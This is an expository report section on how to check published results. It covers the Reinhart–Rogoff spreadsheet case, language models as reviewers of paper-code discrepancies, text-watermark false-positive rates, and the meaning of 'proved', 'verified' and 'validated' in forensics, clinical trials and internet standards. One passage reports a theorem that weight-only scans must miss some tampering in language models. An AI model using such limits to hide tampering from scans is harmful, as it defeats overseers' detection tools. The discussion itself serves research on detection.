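Rewriting an analysis and then reading the original can work well, as it did in a dispute in economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of annual output had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, tried to reproduce the result from public data for a class and could not. He asked for the original spreadsheet, which Reinhart and Rogoff sent him in 2013.

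Herndon and his teachers, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, found three main problems. The best known is a formula that left out five of the 20 countries (Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark). The omission changed the average by only about 0.3 percentage points.

The other two problems mattered more. The calculation left out some of the available years, including 1946 to 1949 for New Zealand. New Zealand then had only one high-debt year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6% (recorded in the spreadsheet as 7.9%). The calculation also gave each country equal weight regardless of how many years it had spent in the high-debt group, so New Zealand's one year counted as much as the United Kingdom's 19. With all its high-debt years included, New Zealand's average growth was 2.6%. Since the average covered only seven countries, replacing −7.9% with 2.6% would by itself raise it by 1.5 percentage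 points.

After correcting all three, Herndon, Ash and Pollin got average growth of 2.2%. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the formula was wrong. They defended the weighting, said the missing data had not been ready when they did the work, and pointed out that growth was still lower in the high-debt group than in less indebted countries.

Without the spreadsheet, Herndon would have known only that his results didn't match the published ones, and he would have had good reason to suspect his own program. He could hardly have guessed that a formula stopped five rows early. The spreadsheet also allowed him to separate a plain mistake from a choice about weighting that economists could reasonably debate. But he had a reason to ask for the file because he had tried to rebuild the result and failed, and nobody had published these problems in the three years before he tried.

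### Language models as code reviewers

People rarely have time to compare a paper with all of its code, so researchers have started testing whether language models can do it. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code from reproducibility papers and GitHub issues, and generated 543 artificial ones. The best of the 22 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, detected only 46.7% of the real discrepancies.

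The models had particular trouble with details that a paper leaves out, the kind of discrepancy that mattered in FST. They also did worse on long inputs and on papers outside their training data. Poor performance on unfamiliar papers is a serious weakness in a reviewer, because most papers that need checking are new. Newer models may do better. People had already noticed the real discrepancies, and nobody knows whether the ones people overlook are also harder for models.

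A model's failure to find a discrepancy is therefore only weak evidence that the code matches the paper. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a detector's code departs from the paper in some important way, and the model finds 46.7% of such departures. If the model reports none, that probability falls to about 12% if it never raises false alarms, but only to 16% if it raises them for 30% of faithful programs.

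False alarms are a problem. A paper may describe in one sentence what takes 200 lines of code, and a model can wrongly report the extra detail as a contradiction. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which several models look for discrepancies, negotiate how much detail a fair comparison requires, and filter out trivial findings. The system improved both recall and precision by up to 22.8% over earlier methods. A human can usually check a reported discrepancy much faster than search for one, so even an imperfect model is useful if its reports are specific.

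Checkers also have options that take less work when authors won't release their code. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit their training logs, the detector's outputs and the code that calculates the metric. Five experienced reviewers took about five minutes to check a short metric script and between 45 minutes and an hour to check a longer one. This method can catch mistakes in calculating or reporting a figure, but it can't rule out leakage, and authors could forge the files.

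### Which check finds which error

If both checks are possible, the re-implementation should usually come first, because a programmer who has read the original code can no longer write a clean-room version. A reviewer can read the original code just as well afterwards, and can use any mismatches between the two versions to decide where to look. If time is short and the code is available, it is probably better to rerun it and spend a few hours reading the parts that select data, handle errors and set the threshold than to attempt a full re-implementation.

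In the table, E marks an entry supported by at least one documented case or experiment, and R marks one based on reasoning. "Signals" means the check may produce a mismatch without showing its cause. A data audit means examining the files and labels themselves. New data means testing the detector on freshly collected cases.

| Error | Rerun | Re-implementation | Code review | Data audit | New data |
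|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding slip in the original | No (R) | Signals (E) | Often finds it (E) | Rarely (R) | Sometimes signals (R) |
| Undocumented step | No (R) | Signals (E) | Often finds it (E) | No (R) | Rarely (R) |
| Undisclosed removal of cases | No (R) | Signals (E) | Often finds it (E) | Sometimes, by counting items (R) | Sometimes signals (R) |
| Undisclosed tuning on test data | No (R) | Signals if the effect is large (R) | Yes, if the tuning code is available (R) | No (R) | Signals (R) |
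| Released code is not the version used | Signals (E) | No (R) | Rarely (R) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Figure from a lucky training run | Yes, with new seeds (R) | Signals, with several runs (R) | Only if the code selects the best run (R) | No (R) | Signals (R) |
| Leakage in the described method | No (R) | No (R) | Yes, if the reader recognises it (E) | Sometimes (E) | Usually signals (R) |
| Wrong or contradictory labels | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Yes (E) | Only with better labels (R) |
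| Positives and negatives from different sources | No (R) | No (E) | Rarely (R) | Yes (E) | Signals, unless the new data share the flaw (E) |
| Different cases in use | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Rarely (R) | Yes, if the cases resemble those in use (E) |

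## When a result may be called proven, verified or validated

A proof needs premises, verification needs a requirement, and validation needs an intended use. People often write that a successful check "proves", "verifies" or "validates" the original result, but if they don't state the premises, requirement or intended use, readers can't tell whether the word applies to the computation claim, the measurement claim or the transfer claim.

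### What a proof can establish

A proof derives a conclusion from stated premises, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if a detector flags 900 of 1,000 positives and 10 of 1,000 negatives, it can be proven that its precision on those items is 98.9%. The premises are the counts and the definition of precision, so the proof holds whether or not the items labelled positive are really malware.

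The best-known theorem about detectors is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. Let $p_1(x)$ be the probability of observing $x$ if the item is a positive, and $p_0(x)$ the probability if it is a negative. By the lemma, if a detector flags $x$ exactly when $p_1(x) > k\,p_0(x)$, for some fixed positive $k$, no other detector with the same or a lower false-positive rate has a higher true-positive rate.

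The proof is short. Let $d^*(x)$ be 1 if this detector flags $x$ and 0 if not, and let $d(x)$ be the same for the rival. Then for every $x$,

$$\big(d^*(x) - d(x)\big)\big(p_1(x) - k\,p_0(x)\big) \ge 0,$$

because the first factor is positive only where the second is positive, and negative only where the second is zero or negative. Adding this up over all $x$ gives $t^* - t \ge k(f^* - f)$, where $t$ and $f$ are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If the rival's $f$ is no higher than $f^*$, its $t$ can't be higher than $t^*$.

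Suppose a malware detector can distinguish only three kinds of app.

| Kind of app | Share of malicious apps | Share of benign apps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5% | 120 |
| B | 30% | 0.5% | 60 |
| C | 10% | 99% | 0.1 |

Flagging kinds A and B catches 90% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the lemma guarantees that no detector with the same information can do better at that rate. But the shares in the table come from data, and they can change without making the lemma false. If 60% of next year's malware is of kind C, the same detector will catch 40%.

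Nobody can prove an error rate on real cases, because it depends on which cases occur. Even the Clopper–Pearson interval, which rests on a theorem, assumes that the test items are independent random draws from the cases of interest. We can't derive that assumption mathematically, though careful sampling can make it plausible.

### Watermarks and the false-positive rate

Developers of text watermarks have probably come closest to a proven error rate. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one common scheme, a secret key and the few preceding tokens determine a random "green" part of the vocabulary at each step, and the model is biased towards choosing tokens from it. The detector uses the key to count the green tokens. A human writer doesn't know the key, so green tokens should appear in human text only by chance.

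If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked text of 256 tokens should contain about 64 green ones. Suppose the detector flags any text with at least 92 green tokens. If every token independently has a one-in-four chance of being green, the binomial distribution gives a false-positive rate of about 7 in 100,000. Early detectors instead used a Z-test, a normal approximation that gives less than 3 in 100,000.

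Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, pointed out that researchers had checked theoretical false-positive rates on only about 500 unwatermarked texts, far too few to test very low rates. They scored 100,000 Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens with ten keys each, which gave a million tests for each version of the detector. The observed false-positive rates were much higher than the theoretical ones.

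One cause was the normal approximation, which breaks down for short or repetitive texts. The other was repetition itself. If the same token follows the same preceding tokens twice, the key makes it green both times or neither time. Suppose that 100 of the 256 tokens are one such repeat, as in a long run of blank lines. About one key in four makes all 100 green, which gives the text about 139 green tokens, far above the threshold of 92, so its false-positive rate is about 25%. Fernandez's team found an ordinary Wikipedia text whose repeated tokens gave it a score so high that the theoretical probability of reaching it by chance was $10^{-21}$.

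A standard score should have a variance of 1. *ByteMark* (2026) gives the general formula for this score's variance as $\sum A_i^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of scored positions in the text and $A_i$ is the number of times distinct combination $i$ of context and token occurs. In the example with blank lines, the variance is about 40.

Fernandez and colleagues replaced the Z-test with exact formulas and scored each combination only once. The observed rates then matched the theory, except for a small gap when the key did not depend on the preceding tokens. The original mathematics was valid, but one of its premises was false for ordinary text. A clean-room re-implementation would have used the same formula and probably matched the original on the same 500 texts.

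#### Later checks of the assumptions

In a second scheme, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed, the key gives every possible token a random number $R$ between 0 and 1, and the model favours tokens with high numbers. The detector adds up $-\ln(1-R)$ over the $T$ tokens of a text. If the text is unwatermarked and its tokens' numbers are independent, the chance that the total exceeds $s$ is exactly

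$$P(S_T > s) = \frac{\Gamma(T,s)}{\Gamma(T)},$$

where the numerator is the upper incomplete gamma function. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, built on this scheme at Meta. Their more sensitive detector gives some tokens more weight, which makes the formula approximate, so they tested it on a million Wikipedia passages. The observed false-positive rate never exceeded the nominal one. They also criticise one of the two detectors for SynthID-Text, Google's rival watermark, because it is trained on examples and offers no controlled false-positive rate.

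Other tests have also found false-positive rates at or below the nominal level. *DenMark* (2026) reports that a detector with a nominal rate of 1% averaged just over 0.6% across 100 keys, and no key's rate exceeded 1%. In *TANGO* (2026), natural text departed from the assumed distribution, but towards lower scores, which makes false positives less likely. None of its 500 natural texts crossed a threshold that should flag about 3 in 100,000. With that sample, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.74%, more than 200 times the theoretical rate, so confidence in the lower figure still rests mostly on the theory.

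An error in the assumptions can be harmless for one purpose and serious for another. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (Ye, 2026) estimates what share of a large collection came from a watermarked model. It assumes a distribution for human text, and tests on 12,000 human documents scored under three keys found no robust departure from it. In simulations, an error of 0.01 in that distribution did no harm with 2,000 documents, but with 100,000 the bounds covered the true share less often than they should. This is because random variation shrinks as the collection grows, while the error stays the same size. If 5% of human documents should be flagged, an extra percentage point is about two standard deviations with 2,000 documents and more than 14 with 100,000.

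A true guarantee may also cover less than its user thinks. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proves a bound that rises with the number of keys a detector tries. If the false-match rate is 1 in 100,000 per key and there are 10,000 independent keys, one for each user, the chance of a false match with at least one user is about 9.5%. Some guarantees hold only on average. *Watermarking* (2026) simulated a detector with a threshold set from 500 examples of each kind and a false-attribution target of 1%. Across 60 such sets, the actual rate had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, so any one deployed detector may exceed the target.

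The word "optimal" needs the same care. Fernandez's team used the Neyman–Pearson lemma to derive the optimal score for Aaronson's scheme. It worked extremely well on unedited text, but after any editing it was no better than the ordinary score, and sometimes worse, because the derivation assumes unedited text.

Proofs are often more useful for showing limits that better code cannot remove. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (2026) constructs a scheme and derives its detection rate as $\sum_x \min\{P(x), \alpha\}$, where $P(x)$ is the probability that the model writes text $x$ and $\alpha$ is the permitted false-positive rate. If a model gives the same short answer half the time and $\alpha$ is 1%, that answer contributes only one percentage point to the detection rate.

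### Proofs about programs

It is also possible to prove properties of a detector's code, for instance that it adds up the specified weights correctly for every possible app. Computer scientists have long disagreed about what such proofs are worth.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people have read the proof, simplified it, taught it and used it in further work. They added that proofs about programs tend to be long and dull, and hardly anyone reads them, so they don't earn this trust.

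Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof mechanically, have weakened this objection. Readers no longer have to follow the whole proof, but they must trust the checking program. They must also understand the theorem, because mechanical checking won't reveal whether it is about the wrong property.

James Fetzer's objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) is harder to avoid. He distinguished an algorithm, which is abstract, from a program running on a physical machine. A proof can show what follows if the machine behaves as assumed, but whether it does is an empirical question. Ten computer scientists protested in a joint letter that he had misrepresented the aims of program verification. His basic point is correct, though it doesn't make proofs useless.

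In the 1980s Jon Bentley published a version of binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list, with an argument that it was correct. His version found the middle of a range by adding the two end positions and halving the sum. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that the Java version, which he had based on Bentley's, failed on lists of about a billion items or more. Bentley's argument relied on ordinary arithmetic, where sums have no upper limit, but in Java a sum above 2,147,483,647, the largest number the variable could hold, came out negative.

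A proof with better premises can be excellent evidence. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, on randomly generated programs. They found errors in every compiler they tried, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof for much of its code. CompCert's errors were in parts that the proof didn't cover, and they found no wrong translation in the proven part after six years of processor time spent testing.

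For a detector's scoring code, a machine-checked proof would therefore be stronger evidence than a match on 2,000 test items, because it would cover every input. Someone trying to prove that the code follows the description would discover the earlier hypothetical rule that passes any file over 100 megabytes, because that rule would make the theorem false. But the proof wouldn't show that the labels are correct or that the detector will work on next year's malware.

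In an online discussion, a developer of a scanner for tampered language models said the project had a machine-checked theorem that a scan which only reads a model's weights must miss some tampering that shows up when the model runs. The developer also admitted that one of the project's own weight scans had flagged all 210 of the harmless community-made add-ons in a test. The theorem concerns what such scans can detect in principle, not how often they raise false alarms, so it did not predict this result.

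### Verification and validation

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems, software and hardware, defines verification as providing objective evidence that a product meets the requirements for each stage of development. It defines validation as providing evidence that the product solves the right problem and suits its intended use and its users' needs. Engineers do not all use the terms this way. Under the aviation software standard DO-178B, they validate the requirements and verify the finished product.

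The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* defines verification as objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements. Validation is verification in which those requirements are adequate for an intended use. Validation therefore applies only to a particular use. In the vocabulary's example, laboratories may take a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water and also validate it for human blood serum.

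Suppose the running example's detector must have a true-positive rate of at least 88% and a false-positive rate of at most 2% on the named test set. The counts of 900 and 10 verify that it meets this requirement. Whether the requirement is adequate depends on the use. In the earlier example of a million apps, only about 8% of the detector's flags were correct. That is far too low for a store that deletes flagged apps automatically, but it might be good enough for choosing which apps get a slow second scan, since the scan would cover about 1% of the apps and 90% of the malware.

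Machine learning adds a third meaning of "validation". Developers use a "validation set" to tune the detector, so good performance on it is neither validation in either sense above nor a clean test.

#### The objection that nobody can verify a model

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994) that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. They use "verify" to mean establish that something is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof, where every relevant component is known. A groundwater model relies on measurements of the rock that are always incomplete and on many assumptions that may be wrong.

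A match with observations doesn't prove a hypothesis. Suppose a colleague says she will stay at home and write if it rains. Finding her at home doesn't show that it is raining, because she might have stayed in anyway. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Similarly, a high score on the test set doesn't show that a detector recognises malicious code, because one that recognises traces of the app store will also score well.

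Errors can also cancel out. If one bug makes a detector miss 30 malicious apps that a correct implementation would catch, and another makes it flag 30 that a correct implementation would miss, the total of 900 looks right. Oreskes and colleagues point out that there is often no way to detect this. With a detector, a checker can sometimes do so by comparing the two programs' scores item by item.

They also criticise hydrologists who tune a model on half of the data, test it on the other half, and call the test verification. The test usually goes badly and the modellers make further adjustments, so the second half becomes part of the tuning. Developers who adjust a detector after looking at its test results also make the test data part of the tuning.

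Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, are more optimistic. They argue that people can verify computer code and its numerical solutions with a high degree of confidence, and that the main difficulty is validating the underlying mathematical model. The disagreement is partly about words. Oreskes and her co-authors accept that the closed mathematical parts of a model may be verifiable, but they would call comparing a numerical solution with a known exact one "benchmarking". Ecologists also disagree about validation, which some authors consider essential and others impossible, according to Rykiel (1996).

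The argument of Oreskes and her colleagues is too strong to serve as a standard for evidence. By their own account it applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it can't be used to distinguish a well-tested detector from a poor one. It is much more useful as advice about language, because a judge or a hospital manager who reads that a detector is "verified" may well take this to mean that its results are true. Oreskes and her colleagues prefer "confirmation", which comes in degrees, and neutral descriptions of how closely predictions fit the data.

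The computation claim comes closest to being about a closed system here. With the program, files and random seed fixed, another run will normally establish the output. The claim is still partly open because it concerns the method as described, and descriptions leave out details.

### What different fields require

#### Forensic science

In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) distinguished two kinds of validity for forensic methods. Foundational validity requires empirical studies by more than one group, under conditions like those of intended use, that show the method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate and measure how often it is wrong. Validity as applied requires evidence that the examiner can use the method reliably and did so in the case at hand. In this report's terms, foundational validity supports the measurement claim and a limited transfer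 claim to similar cases, and validity as applied extends that support to a particular case.

For matching bullets and cartridge cases to a gun, the council found only one appropriately designed study, which estimated a false-positive rate of 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46. It concluded that the method fell short of this standard because one study can't show that the result is reproducible. It also ruled out experience, professional certification and agreement among practitioners as substitutes for measured error rates.

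According to a PCAST addendum, the US Justice Department objected that PCAST had overlooked many published studies. When PCAST asked which ones, the department had none to add.

For software that interprets DNA mixtures, the council asked whether the method is scientifically valid and, separately, whether the program implements it correctly. A re-implementation helps answer the second question. On the first, the council accepted some programs only for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. A statement of validation should specify limits like these so that a court knows which samples it covers.

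The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later reviewed the same field. In its 2021 draft, NIST concluded that too little data was public for outsiders to assess how reliable the methods were. The final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), covers 20 published comparisons of such programs and discusses what data an independent assessment would need. A supplement, *Summarized Information from Publicly Accessible Validation Studies* (Butler, 2024), collects the validation results that are public. If a laboratory keeps its results private, outsiders cannot check them, even if it validated its software properly.

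#### Clinical trials

Drug companies routinely use a method close to clean-room re-implementation, called double programming, to check the tables that regulators read. One programmer writes code that turns the patient data from a trial into these tables. A second programmer does the same from the same written specification, without looking at the first programmer's code, and a computer compares the two outputs. The programmers then investigate every difference until the outputs agree. Double programming is an industry custom more than a legal requirement.

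Independent re-implementation is verification under IEEE 1012, although companies often call it "validation". It supports the claim that the result was computed correctly. It can reveal that one programmer counted a patient twice, but not that the specification defines "recovery" badly.

Working until the outputs agree is more reasonable here because the aim is to produce a correct table and neither output is assumed to be right. When they differ, the programmers have to go back to the specification to decide which one is wrong. The same method would be a poor way to test a published figure, for the reasons given earlier about known targets.

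#### Internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the rules computers use to communicate, also relies on independent implementations. Under its 1996 rules, a specification could advance to the second of three levels only if at least two independent implementations, from different code bases, worked together. Authors had to remove any feature that lacked two such implementations. The task force simplified the levels in 2011 but still asks for two independent implementations that work together, along with widespread use.

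This rule tests the document more than the programs. If two teams can build compatible software from the text alone, the text is probably complete enough. Published detectors rarely undergo such a test, though it would be useful because the computation claim depends on a description other people can follow.

Compatibility doesn't show that the design is good. In 2009 researchers found that an attacker could insert data at the start of someone else's connection over TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Many independent implementations had this flaw because they followed the standard correctly.

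### Wording that the evidence supports

PCAST said that if studies find a method's false-positive rate to be 1 in 50, an expert witness should not imply that it is lower. Someone checking a detector should likewise state the premises whenever they write "proved", the requirement whenever they write "verified", and the use whenever they write "validated". The figures below are invented, except those from the running example or the watermark calculation.

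| Evidence | Correct | Overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | "The authors' code, run on their data, again flagged 900 positives and 10 negatives." | "We independently confirmed the detector's accuracy." |
| Matching clean-room re-implementation | "We wrote new code from the paper without seeing the original. On the same test set it flagged 904 positives and 9 negatives, within the tolerance we had fixed." | "We verified that the detector catches 90% of malware." |
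| Mismatch | "Our version flagged 840 positives. We ruled out differences in the data and the metric, but have not found the cause." | "The published result is false." |
| Code review | "Two reviewers read the code that selects data and computes scores, and found no departure from the paper." | "The code contains no errors." |
| Proof of an error rate | "If tokens in unwatermarked text are independently green with probability 1/4, the false-positive rate is below 7 in 100,000." | "The detector provably accuses fewer than 7 innocent writers in 100,000." |
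| Machine-checked proof about code | "The scoring function returns the specified sum for every valid input, assuming that the compiler and hardware work correctly." | "The detector is provably correct." |
| Data audit | "A specialist re-examined 200 randomly chosen malicious apps and disagreed with two of the labels." | "The labels are correct." |
| Test on new data | "On 2,000 malicious apps that we collected from two stores in 2026, the detector caught 81%." | "The detector catches 81% of new malware." |
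| Validation for a stated use | "In a three-month trial at this store, the detector met our advance requirements for choosing which apps get a second scan." | "The detector is validated." |
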